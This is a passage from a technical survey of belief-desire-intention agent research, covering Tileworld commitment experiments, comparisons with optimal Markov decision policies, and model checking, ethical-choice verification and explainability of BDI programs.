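These omissions are harmless for an engineer choosing a design, but they matter more to someone who wants to know whether an agent will behave like a maximiser. A program that calculated the expected utility of every action could have all four weak properties, and if it also stored its beliefs and commitments, it could meet the strong notion. AGENT-0 also meets the strong notion, but it contains no utilities. The way to tell such systems apart is to look at how each one chooses among its options and what can make it give up a choice.

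## 1990–2024: How firmly to commit, and how BDI compares with optimal choice

Bratman and colleagues did not specify the override conditions in 1988. In 1990, Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld to test some possible conditions. Other researchers simplified Tileworld and used it to compare agents that stuck to their plans with agents that kept revising them. Later experiments compared BDI agents with agents that followed a policy calculated in advance.

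### Tileworld and the first override rule

Tileworld is a square grid on which things appear and disappear while an agent moves about. In the original version, as Cariani describes it, some cells are obstacles, some contain loose tiles and others form holes. The agent earns a hole's points by pushing a tile into every cell of the hole. Pollack and Ringuette intended the grid as an abstract version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

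Their agent ran a version of IRMA, the 1988 architecture. When it deliberated, it could simply choose the hole with the highest score, or it could divide each score by a rough measure of the work involved:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, t))

LV stands for "likely value", a is the agent, h is the hole, and the sum covers each tile t needed to fill the hole. The distances to the tiles count double, presumably because the agent has to walk to each tile and push it back.

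The filter override, which lets an option through even though it conflicts with the agent's plan, used a simpler test. The agent reconsidered if

score(new hole) − score(current hole) > v

where v is a threshold that the experimenter sets. A high threshold produces an agent that rarely reconsiders. With v at minus infinity, every new hole reaches deliberation.

Suppose v is 20 and the agent is working on a hole worth 30. The hole is two steps away and needs one tile, which lies two steps from the hole, so its likely value is 30 / (2 + 4) = 5. A hole worth 60 then appears four steps away. It needs two tiles, which lie three and five steps from it, so its likely value is 60 / (4 + 6 + 10) = 3. The scores differ by 30, which is more than v, so the agent stops to deliberate. It keeps working on the first hole, which has the higher likely value. Bratman and colleagues would classify this as unhelpful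 caution, because deliberating did not change the agent's plan.

The threshold uses scores because the agent can read them immediately. In a world this simple, however, working out the likely values takes hardly any longer. Pollack and Ringuette remarked that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple, and Pollack later acknowledged in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that an agent had very little to deliberate about in the original Tileworld.

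### Bold and cautious agents

David Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the world further. They removed the tiles, so an agent scored by walking to a hole, and they made planning take a fixed amount of time. The agent always knew where all the holes were and planned a correct route to one hole at a time.

Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness by dividing the points it scored by the total value of all the holes that appeared during the game. Each data point was the average of only five games, so small differences between agents could be due to chance. They made the world change faster or slower by altering its clock speed relative to the agent's.

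Kinny and Georgeff compared three agents. The bold agent carried out its whole plan before making another, the cautious agent replanned after every step, and a third replanned after every four steps. All three replanned on a schedule, regardless of what had happened in the meantime. "Bold" and "cautious" had meant something slightly different in 1988, when the terms described how an agent responds to a particular incompatible option.

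When planning took four units of time, the bold agent did best, and much of its advantage came from planning less often. To reach a hole ten steps away, it plans once and arrives after 14 units. The agent that replans every four steps plans three times and needs 22 units. The cautious agent plans ten times and needs 50, and by then the hole may well have disappeared.

When planning took little time, the cautious agent did as well as the bold one in fast-changing worlds, but no better. The bold agent wasted time in such worlds walking towards holes that no longer existed, so Kinny and Georgeff tried a bold agent that also replanned when its target vanished. This agent beat the more cautious ones throughout.

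In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the original bold agent resembles a blindly committed one, while the improved agent is single-minded, because it gives up an intention it can no longer achieve. The result supports their proposal that an agent should follow its plan by default and respond only to changes that matter. But it comes from a world where the agent could tell, without using any time or resources, whether its target was still there.

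In Kinny and Georgeff's results, cautious agents caught up only with an agent that could not notice that its target had vanished, and only when planning took little time. Later writers often report a simpler result. Cariani, for example, writes that agents that never reconsider do better in slow-changing worlds and that cautious agents do best in very fast ones. Kinny and Georgeff's results do not support the second claim.

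A later experiment by Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, gives the usual summary some support. They tested bold and cautious agents on a 20×20 grid, running 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. When planning took no time, the cautious agent outperformed the bold one once the world took about 28 steps for each step of the agent. But their bold agent, too, never replanned mid-plan, even if its target had gone. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell more than any other agent's.

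Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. Her agent could carry several tiles at once, but doing so used fuel faster, and it had to refuel at a filling station. It could build stockpiles, and it earned extra points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, running 51 trials of each combination. Her agents used a filter override, so they reconsidered in response to events rather than on a schedule. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

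The most committed agent did better on average at every speed, but not by much. Its advantage was greatest at moderate speeds and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. Pollack explains that in a slow world an agent has few new options and plenty of time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, filtering saves more, but the agent also completes fewer of its tasks, so each good opportunity it filters out matters more. She also found that making an agent more committed stopped helping beyond a certain point.

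### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

All these agents had a level of commitment that their designers had fixed in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent to adjust its commitment while it was running. They started from a method by Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action the agent can take. The agent has a default action, which here is the next step of its current plan, and compares it with stopping to deliberate. The net value of deliberating is

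value = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent deliberating

The agent deliberates if the value is positive and otherwise takes the next step. This procedure implements the decision theorist's answer to Rao and Georgeff.

Calculating the expected improvement exactly could take longer than deliberating, so Schut and Wooldridge used a rough substitute. In Tileworld, their agent keeps going if

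distance to the intended hole < average distance / new holes

"Average distance" is the mean distance from the agent to every cell on the grid. "New holes" is the agent's estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated, based on how fast the world changes. The right-hand side is a rough guess at how close the nearest new hole might be.

Suppose the intended hole is six steps away and the average distance is ten. If one new hole has probably appeared, the right-hand side is 10 and the agent carries on. If two have probably appeared, it falls to 5 and the agent deliberates. An agent that has nearly reached its target will keep going even if several new holes have appeared.

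When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent, however fast the world changed. As planning took longer, its effectiveness came close to the bold agent's, but it needed far fewer moves. As expected, it also became less committed when the world changed faster.

More surprisingly, it became less committed when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a longer planning period, which makes it attractive to replan sooner. But slower planning also makes each reconsideration take longer. The general formula subtracts a penalty for that time, but the rule for Tileworld does not, which may be why the adaptive agent lost its lead when planning was slow. The experiment also left out Kinny and Georgeff's best performer, a bold agent that notices when its target has disappeared, so it is unclear whether the adaptive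 rule improves on a much simpler one.

### Cariani's objections and his alternative

In 2024, Cariani argued that none of these rules answers the question Bratman and colleagues had left open. Pollack and Ringuette's threshold depends on scores, so it may work badly even in a slightly different game. For instance, if the agent only has to reach a certain total as soon as possible, a small hole nearby may be worth more to it than a large one far away. Kinny and Georgeff's schedules are general enough, but they make an agent reconsider because time has passed, when it should reconsider in response to changes in its surroundings or in itself.

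Cariani rejects the obvious way to generalise the threshold, which is to compare how desirable the two options are overall, because deliberation presumably makes that comparison already, so the filter would save nothing.

Cariani also examines the adaptive rule, which Schut and Wooldridge developed further with Parsons. He finds its choice of two quantities, average distance and the number of new holes, somewhat arbitrary, because the values and locations of those holes also affect whether deliberation is worthwhile. His deeper objection is that the agent runs a quick test on its environment without really reasoning about its own reasoning, and that calling the two sides of the test estimates of expected value explains nothing further.

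This second objection matters less to an engineer, who wants a test that works and takes little computation, and may not mind what it is called. The first is more serious, because anyone using the rule outside Tileworld would have to invent new quantities to replace the old ones.

Cariani's own proposal keeps the idea of a threshold but applies it to the separate factors that make an option desirable, which he calls determinants. Only known determinants count, meaning those that the agent can assess at little or no cost. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one known determinant dᵢ,

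dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is a threshold for that determinant.

Suppose the delivery robot is taking a parcel worth 10 to a house three kilometres away. It receives a request to deliver a parcel worth 12 to a house one kilometre away, and it cannot deliver both. The robot's thresholds are 5 points for value and 1.5 kilometres for distance. The new parcel is worth only 2 points more, but its destination is 2 kilometres closer, so the robot deliberates. Whether the second recipient is at home also matters, but it is not part of the test because the robot would have to find out.

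The robot makes this comparison only between options that answer the same question, such as which parcel to deliver next. If it has not yet chosen an answer, new options do not need the override and can wait for ordinary deliberation.

Cariani adds that the agent need not calculate desirability from these factors when it deliberates. It could use a full utility function to deliberate and a rough model of that function to decide when to deliberate. He takes this idea from explainable artificial intelligence, where one program produces a simplified account of what influences another program's decisions.

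The proposal generalizes Pollack and Ringuette's rule, which is the special case in which score is the only determinant. It also has two weaknesses that a simulation might expose. A new option that was slightly better in every respect would never trigger the override, even if its total advantage were large. Conversely, the more determinants a designer lists, the more likely any given option is to exceed one of the thresholds, and the agent could end up deliberating about almost everything. Cariani calls for simulations to compare his account with the alternatives but does not run any.

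He also does not discuss orders to stop. As in IRMA, the designer would have to provide for them, here by making obedience a known determinant.

*Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, also from 2024, covers the next step, which is revising the intentions. It notes that researchers have studied intention revision much less than belief revision.

### Counting the states of Tileworld

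Comparing agents with one another does not show how far they all fall short of the best possible performance. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons (2004) tried to measure this gap by treating Tileworld as a Markov decision process and computing an optimal policy. They used the simplified version without tiles, in which the agent can move in eight directions.

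Whether a computer can find the policy depends on the number of states. On an n×n grid, the agent can be in any of n² cells. Each of those cells either contains a hole or does not, which allows 2 to the power n² arrangements of holes. The total is therefore

number of states = n² × 2^(n²)

For n = 3, this is 9 × 512 = 4,608. The number then grows very quickly:

| Size of grid | Number of states |
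|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4,608 |
| 4×4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5×5 | 838,860,800 |
| 7×7 | about 10^16 |
| 10×10 | about 10^32 |

For the 20×20 grid that Schut and Wooldridge used, the formula gives about 10^123 states. Simari and Parsons put the practical limit at a 4×4 grid, or perhaps 5×5 on a good computer. A BDI agent avoids this difficulty because it only has to plan a route to one hole, which takes time proportional to the size of the grid.

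Simari and Parsons had to simplify the problem to get any further. One method was to let the agent consider only the nearest one, two or three holes. With three holes, a 7×7 grid has slightly under a million states, which a computer can manage. But the agent then ignores other holes that matter. If two holes are equally close and one is next to a cluster of others, an agent following an optimal policy heads for that one, but an agent that considers only the nearest hole has no reason to prefer it. Simari and Parsons tried adding a measure of how crowded each hole's neighbourhood was, but this unexpectedly made the results worse.

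Their other method was a moving window. They solved a 4×4 grid exactly, then overlapped four copies of it to make a 7×7 window with the agent in the middle, so the agent could see only three cells in each direction. Each copy gave an action, and the agent took the one with the highest expected utility.

### Small grids and large grids

On the 7×7 grid, the best of these approximations considered three holes. It did better than an adaptive BDI agent that Schut had built, even when the BDI agent could plan instantly, so planning time alone did not explain the BDI agent's disadvantage. The BDI agent probably did worse because it planned for one hole at a time, whereas the approximate policy could take into account which holes the agent could reach next.

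On the 20×20 grid, the order was reversed. Simari and Parsons compared the moving window and the three-hole approximation with a BDI agent that took two steps to make a plan. The BDI agent was far better when the world changed slowly and was never worse. The gap closed only when the world changed extremely fast, and holes tended to vanish before any agent could reach them.

The experiment behind this second result compared agents with different amounts of information as well as different ways of choosing. The BDI agent could see the whole grid, while the other agents relied on solutions for a small part of it. Simari and Parsons call their approximations somewhat crude and their work preliminary, and they name a more sophisticated method they had not yet tried. Their experiment shows only that a simple BDI agent can beat a poor approximation to an optimal policy.

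The result on the small grid is more robust, because even a simplified policy beat the BDI agent. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons (2011) also found that the policy does consistently better in small worlds but loses this advantage when the world is too large to compute the policy exactly.

### From a decision tree to intentions

The two approaches are closer in theory than this competition suggests. For example, in their 1991 paper on deliberation, Rao and Georgeff set out a way to convert decision trees into possible worlds.

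Their example is Phil, a member of the United States House of Representatives who could stand for the House again or for the Senate. Before deciding, he can commission an opinion poll on whether voters approve of the switch. If he stands for the House, he is sure to keep his seat, which is worth 200 to him. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300, and losing the Senate race is worth 100.

A decision tree for this problem has two kinds of node. At decision nodes, Phil chooses whether to hold a poll and which seat to stand for. At chance nodes, events beyond his control determine what the poll finds and whether he would win a Senate race. The conversion removes each chance node by making a copy of the tree for each possible outcome, in which that outcome is certain. It repeats this until only Phil's decisions are left.

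The result is four trees. In one of them, a poll would favour the switch and Phil would win a Senate race. Each tree's probability is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. The chance of a favourable poll is 0.42, so if Phil had a 0.6 chance of winning after such a poll, this tree would have a probability of 0.42 × 0.6, or about 0.25.

These four trees are Phil's goal worlds, and his belief worlds have the same probabilities. The belief worlds also contain the option of retiring from politics. Phil believes he could retire, but he does not take the option seriously, and it is not among his goals.

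When he deliberates, his intentions depend on his decision rule. Under maximin, he intends to stand for the House whatever happens, because the House is worth 200 for certain and the worst result of a Senate race is 100. If he maximises expected value, the Senate race is worth 100 + 200p, where p is his chance of winning it, so he prefers it only if p is above one half. In the example, a favourable poll raises p above one half and an unfavourable one does not. He therefore intends to hold the poll, then stand for the Senate if it is favourable and for the House if it is not. His intention worlds are his goal worlds with all the other branches cut.

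Up to this point, intentions only record what decision theory recommends, but they also affect the next decision. If Phil already intended to stand for the Senate, his next decision tree would have no branches for the House. An intention can also create the decision problem, since Phil may be considering these options only because he intends to become rich and famous. Rao and Georgeff suggest that an agent could use the logic of belief, goal and intention to keep track of its commitments, switch to a decision tree to deliberate, and switch back afterwards.

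### From policies to plans and back

In a 2006 paper, Simari and Parsons make a similar connection for sequences of choices. They use "intention" for a state that the agent has committed to reaching, and call a sequence of actions for reaching it an intention-plan, or i-plan. Unlike a policy, an i-plan covers only the states along one route.

To extract an i-plan from a policy, one follows the policy from the agent's present state, assuming that every action has its most likely result, until one reaches a state that is better than those around it. This state is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the plan. In one of their examples, the agent starts in state S18, where the policy prescribes a3. The most likely result is S23, where the policy prescribes a2, which most likely leads to S28. If S28 is better than the states around it, the agent's intention is to reach S28 and its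 plan is a3 followed by a2.

In the other direction, one starts with a plan and gives increasing values to the states along its route. If the agent plans to go from S18 through S15 to S25, these states could receive the values 1, 2 and 3, and every other state 0. An agent that always moves towards higher values will then carry out the plan, but it will not know what to do if an action misfires and takes it off the route. Simari and Parsons therefore run value iteration, a standard method that calculates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. After a few rounds, the states near the route also have values, so an agent that strays can find its way back, and enough rounds produce a complete policy.

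Simari and Parsons conclude that the BDI model is "not inherently sub-optimal". If an agent always chooses the best intention and then the best plan for it, its plans will match an optimal policy. They explain that real BDI agents rarely manage this because they normally choose an intention before looking for a plan, so they don't yet know how much effort each end would take or how likely they are to achieve it. The delivery robot might choose the more valuable parcel and only then discover that the road to the house is nearly always blocked.

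Their claim also needs care when actions can fail. Suppose the robot can take a northern road, which gets it to the house with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it stuck, or a southern road, which gets it there with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it beside a third road that is always open. If the robot judges each plan as a fixed sequence of actions, it will prefer the northern road. An optimal policy would send it south, because it is then sure to arrive eventually. The plan agrees with the policy only if the robot considers how it would recover from a failure, which simple linear plans leave out.

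Simari and Parsons point out that carrying out the complete mapping from plans to policies saves no work, because working out what a BDI agent would do in every state takes at least as much computation as solving the Markov decision process directly. They think a partial mapping could be useful. A robot planning a route through a building mostly needs to know which room to go to next, so its plans could show which states to group together. One could then compute a policy for moving between rooms and a smaller one for moving inside each room.

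The agent in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2016) divides the work differently. It uses BDI methods to manage several goals and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to plan its actions as it runs. A POMDP is a Markov decision process for agents that cannot be sure which state they are in.

### A rival theory or an approximation

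If BDI agents are approximate maximisers, it should be possible to explain their intentions without treating commitment as basic. *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* (Boella, 2002) attempts such an explanation. Its agent starts with a few abstract plans, each of which covers many detailed ones. The agent cannot yet give an abstract plan a single expected utility, so it assigns a range from the expected utility of the worst detailed version to that of the best.

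Suppose the value of delivering a parcel by van ranges from 5 to 9, and by bicycle from 1 to 4. The best bicycle plan is worse than the worst van plan, so the agent drops all the bicycle plans without examining them. It then divides the van plan into more specific plans with narrower ranges. Each round takes time, during which the plans lose value. Another part of the program estimates when a further round would no longer be worthwhile and stops the planning. The agent then adopts the best remaining plan as its intention, even if it is still partly abstract.

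Boella's agent does not go back to look for a better plan, because the same component estimates that the improvement would not justify the time spent searching. Its intentions are therefore partial and stable, as Bratman said they should be, but they follow from utilities, beliefs and the time that thinking takes. Boella also reverses Bratman's order of ends and means, since his agent must examine how it could achieve a goal before that goal becomes an intention.

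This explains well why commitment helps when thinking is slow, but it does not obviously explain why commitment sometimes helps when thinking takes no time. Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds even when planning took no time, and Paglieri and colleagues' language agents also did worse when they replanned too often. Replanning would not hurt a perfect planner, because it would change course only when that was an improvement. These planners were imperfect. The Tileworld agents simply headed for the nearest hole, and a language model may judge the same situation differently each time. Commitment can therefore make up for unreliable judgment as well as for lack of time, so an agent may still need it on a very fast computer.

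In both cases, commitment helps an agent with limited abilities get a better result. Researchers who ran the Tileworld experiments assumed this, because they judged every commitment strategy by its score. By that standard, BDI approximates optimal choice, and a designer who could compute an optimal policy would have no reason to use a BDI agent.

Bratman's theory was also about how people settle on things, which is harder to reconcile with decision theory. Van Hees and Roy (2007) ask whether decision-theoretic models can account for how planning agents commit themselves by forming intentions. The difficulty appears when plans are mapped to policies. Suppose two delivery robots stand at the same crossroads with the same beliefs and utilities, but one has settled on delivering to the north and the other to the south. A policy that depends only on the state of the world prescribes the same action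 for both, whereas two BDI robots will drive off in different directions.

Simari and Parsons acknowledge part of this problem when they describe a policy made from an agent's current plans as a snapshot that may no longer be valid once the agent changes its intention. If we count a robot's intention as part of the state, each robot again follows a policy, although not necessarily an optimal one. Predicting which way a robot will turn then requires knowing what it has already decided, as well as its beliefs and utilities.

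## 1993–2026: Proving, testing and explaining what a BDI agent will do

People can read a BDI program's record of what it has decided, along with the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. An engineer can trace which plans the agent's beliefs allow and which of its goals a plan serves. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues write in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that this kind of account is often hard to extract from a utility function and virtually impossible to get from a neural network.

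A BDI agent can behave badly even when each of its plans is readable and sensible, because the plans can combine in ways their author did not foresee. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines verification as establishing that a system conforms to its specified requirements. Formal verification does this mathematically, and the usual method for BDI programs is model checking.

### Checking every reachable state

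A state is a complete record of a program's memory at one moment. For a BDI program, it includes the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, and how far the agent has got with each plan. A model checker starts from the initial state and works out every state that could come next, allowing for every choice the agent might make and every sensor reading it might receive. It then does the same from each of those states, skipping any it has already examined. If the number of states is finite, the search eventually ends, and the checker has either found a run that breaks the required property or shown that there is none.

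Suppose the delivery robot must stay out of a loading zone when people are there. The designer could write this property as

□(B(person_in_zone) → ¬I(in_zone))

The sign □ means "always", B means that the robot believes something and I that it intends something. The formula requires that the robot never intends to be in the zone while it believes a person is there. The program contains one relevant plan:

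`+!in_zone : not person_in_zone <- drive(zone).`

This looks safe, because the robot can adopt the plan only if it does not believe that anybody is in the zone. But a model checker would find this run:

1. The robot has the goal of being in the zone and believes that nobody is there.
2. It adopts the plan, so it now intends to be in the zone.
3. Before it drives off, its sensor reports a person. The robot now believes that a person is in the zone and still intends to be there.

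The third state breaks the property, because the interpreter checks a plan's condition only when the robot adopts the plan. The designer could add a second plan that drops the intention when somebody appears. The property would still fail briefly, after the robot forms the new belief and before it drops the intention. If the interpreter ran the intentions in turn, the robot might drive off during that moment. The designer would have to give the second plan priority, and might decide that the rule should forbid driving into the zone, not merely intending to be there.

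The operators B and I look like those in the logics of the early 1990s, but their definitions are much simpler and don't need possible worlds. In the checker that Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues in Liverpool use, B(φ) is true if φ follows from the agent's stored beliefs by the programming language's rules. I(φ) is true if φ is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it.

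Model checking is also easier than proving theorems in those logics, because it only requires determining whether one particular program satisfies one formula. Fisher notes in *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework* that many logics combining time with beliefs or goals are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every question in them.

The Liverpool checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's program on a special version of the Java virtual machine that can back up and try a different choice. Most model checkers examine a simplified model of the program, and a mistake in the model can hide a mistake in the program. AJPF checks the code the agent will run, which *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives as its main benefit.

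### Verifying choices instead of consequences

No checker can explore everything that might happen in the physical world. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) therefore verify only what an agent chooses given its beliefs. They require that the agent never believes something bad is happening and never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. The checker gives the agent every combination of relevant sensor readings, including physically implausible ones.

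One of their examples is a robot searching a 3×3 grid for a person buried in rubble. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that the robot will find the person, they also had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

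They also checked programs for satellites that fly in formation and switch to a spare fuel line when a thruster fails. The programmers had not written the programs with verification in mind and had already tested them in simulation and on laboratory hardware. The results below assume, among other things, that requests for a route succeed or that the other satellites respond.

| What the checker proved | What could fail | States | Time |
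|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite will believe it is holding its position | Nothing | 33 | 10 s |
| The same | One thruster, always repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The satellite will believe either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| After the leader believes the group is in a square, it will eventually believe the group is in a line | Nothing | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

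The last search covered a fifth as many states as the one above it but took nearly as long, because the time also depends on how much reasoning the agent does to produce each new state. Dennis and colleagues could not extend the second result to all three thrusters because the search became too large. They call the method's slowness its most urgent problem.

The checker found mistakes that the earlier tests had missed. For example, a satellite might already have abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken, or a thruster it had just repaired might break again. The programmers had to add plans for these cases.

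Proofs about an agent's decisions can be combined with proofs, made by other methods, about their physical effects. In a third example, Dennis and colleagues used a formula for the safe distance between cars that other researchers had already proved would prevent collisions. They then proved that their cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If the car calculates the distance correctly, the two proofs together cover the decision and its physical effect.

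### Why tests miss so much

A small BDI program might have two alternative plans for achieving its main goal. Each plan has three subgoals, each subgoal has two plans of its own, and each of those plans consists of three actions that may succeed or fail. The program has 14 plans and 36 actions in total.

If the agent gives up as soon as an action fails, the program can run in 100 different ways. If the agent instead responds to a failed plan by trying the other plan for the same goal, as many BDI agents do, the number rises to 4,799,752. Another layer of subgoals built the same way would raise it to about 10^38. Recovering from failure is one of the main attractions of BDI programs, but it also accounts for most of this growth. Michael Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield analysed the growth for BDI programs in general and found that failure handling increased the number of behaviours far more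 than they had expected.

Pursuing several intentions at once multiplies the possible runs again. An agent with two intentions of ten steps each can interleave the steps in 184,756 ways. A tester who runs the agent a few thousand times will see only a small fraction of these orderings, and the harmful ones may be rare orderings that nobody thinks to test.

Model checking handles the large number of possible runs better than testing does, because many runs pass through the same states. If only the agent's progress on each of its two intentions matters, there are just 11 × 11 = 121 states to examine. The reduction is smaller when different orders leave the agent with different beliefs, and the satellite results show that the number of states can also grow quickly. Testers can still check individual plans thoroughly, and they can test the sensors and motors that model checking leaves out. But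 a long series of successful trials is weak evidence that a BDI program has no harmful runs.

### Proving that an agent makes the most ethical choice

Dennis and Fisher also used model checking on agents that must sometimes break a rule. In Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an unmanned aircraft normally follows plans that its designers have verified against the rules of the air. If these run out or fail, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent chooses by comparing the most serious violations first.

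In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. The concerns, from least to most serious, are damaging the aircraft, hitting airport equipment, hitting a person and hitting a manned aircraft. The agent turns left, which risks the first two. Turning right would risk damaging the aircraft and hitting a person, and going straight would risk hitting a manned aircraft.

For the verification, Dennis and colleagues used a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the agent's attempts to avoid it. The checker explored every order in which the available plans might succeed or fail. It showed that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated some concern, every other untried plan violated one at least as serious. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016),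 a later paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes the guarantee as being that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The proof depends on the planner's labels. These experiments used stand-in planners that returned prewritten plans for each scenario. If a real planner overlooked a person on the grass, the agent might hit that person without violating the proven property. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) acknowledges that planning and learning are inherently hard to verify, although an agent is most likely to need them in unusual situations.

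The ranking is also crude, because it doesn't account for how likely a violation is. Under these rules, the aircraft would accept a near-certain collision with a person to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a manned aircraft. An expected-utility maximiser with sensible utilities would not make that choice, but it would need probabilities that its designers might not have. The proof shows only that the agent follows its ranking, so it doesn't establish whether the ranking is good.

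An agent that follows its ethical rules perfectly can also still protect people badly. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) simulated a robot on a 5×5 grid with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk into it. Before each move, a component called a consequence engine predicted the outcome of every available action and kept only those that were best for the people. The robot then chose from these the action that brought it closest to its own goal.

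The researchers tested this component separately in 65,536 cases, covering four possible actions that could each have any combination of four bad outcomes. They proved that it selects an action that lets a person fall into the hole only if every other action would too. They also proved that in the simulation, if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a clear path to that person, the person would not fall in.

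Even so, the second person fell into the hole with probability 0.71875. The robot could not detect that anyone was in danger until that person started to move, and by then it had already gone to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. The hole was now between the robot and the second person. The consequence engine predicted only one action ahead, so it could not detect that a harmless move would leave the robot unable to help.

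### Putting probabilities on a BDI program

The figure of 0.71875 came from PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities as well as searching for violations. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach by translating BDI programs into Markov decision processes. Each state consists of the agent's beliefs, its current intentions and the events it has not yet handled. The choices are which event to handle, which plan to adopt and which intention to advance. The probabilities come from actions that may fail.

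The checker can then calculate the best and worst chances of success over all the ways of making those choices, and produce the policy that achieves the best result. In one example, a robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage before they decay. With premium wrapping, each of the four actions succeeds with probability 0.9, so the best chance of saving both products is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. With cheap wrapping, each action succeeds with probability 0.7, and using it for one product lowers the chance to 0.7² × 0.9² = 0.3969. If the robot uses cheap wrapping for both, it will miss a deadline and cannot succeed.

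The worst case is also zero, because a robot that chooses badly between its two intentions will miss a deadline even if every action works. The best policy is to wrap the more urgent product, then the other, and then move both.

Their second example is a rover that must visit two sites, do an experiment at each and return to base. All its movements succeed, yet its chance of completing the mission ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how it interleaves its intentions. In the worst case, it drives to the first site, switches to its other intention before doing the experiment, drives to the second site and then goes back. Because the language discards failed plans, the rover can eventually run out of plans for moving.

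The rover stays committed to both experiments throughout, but it fails because nothing commits it to finishing one before it starts the other. The commitment strategies of the early 1990s do not cover the order in which an agent should pursue several intentions.

The calculated policy solves the problem, but it also makes the agent more like an expected-utility maximiser. An agent that follows it chooses the event, plan and intention that give the highest probability of success, though only from the plans its programmer supplied. A designer could use the same method to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, whatever sequence of choices the agent makes. That limit would be only as reliable as the failure rates in the model.

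### Explanations from beliefs and goals

People can also use the stores that a model checker examines to explain what an agent did. If the delivery robot takes the southern road, its records might show that it intended to reach 12 Elm Street, believed the northern road was closed, and had only one plan left whose condition was true. People can use the same records to explain why it did not go north.

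Bremner and colleagues built such a record into a controller for a small humanoid robot, with another robot standing in for a person. The controller follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. About once a second, it predicts the outcome of each available action, compares the outcomes and logs its beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison.

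In one trial, the robot's goal was to go to a dangerous object, but it went to a safe one instead. The log shows that the person was safe and had given no order, and that going to the dangerous object would have brought the robot within its danger threshold of 1.5 metres. A reader can therefore see that the robot chose the safe object to protect itself. An engineer could see that raising the threshold would make the robot more protective of itself.

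This kind of explanation is more reliable than one constructed afterwards, because it records the steps that produced the choice. But the log shows only how the robot applied its rules, so readers can't learn from it why the designer chose 1.5 metres or whether the robot's predictions were any good. An entry that is clear to an engineer may also mean little to a hospital patient, and only studies with patients can establish how much it helps them.

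Bremner and colleagues also verified that the controller obeys Asimov's laws, although AJPF checked a model of their Python code, not the code itself. They write that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but that one can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating verified properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic could judge whether the engineers had proved what they wanted. This would have helped with the loading zone, where a rule about intentions turned out to differ from the rule about driving that the designer needed.

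### What a learned component takes away

All these proofs assume that the program stays the same. If an agent acquires a new plan, the old search no longer covers everything it might do. Dennis and colleagues suggested in 2013 that agents might one day be able to check new plans against their safety constraints on their own. At the speeds they reported, however, an agent with little time could check only very simple plans.

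Machine learning creates a more serious difficulty. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that use learned components in BDI agents or agents with a similar structure. Of these, 81 use learning to represent beliefs, to plan, or both, and 50 use large language models. Only seven deal with belief revision, the step in which an agent resolves conflicts between new information and its existing beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini think researchers have avoided such steps because they require formal checks, and most learned models can hardly be verified or repaired.

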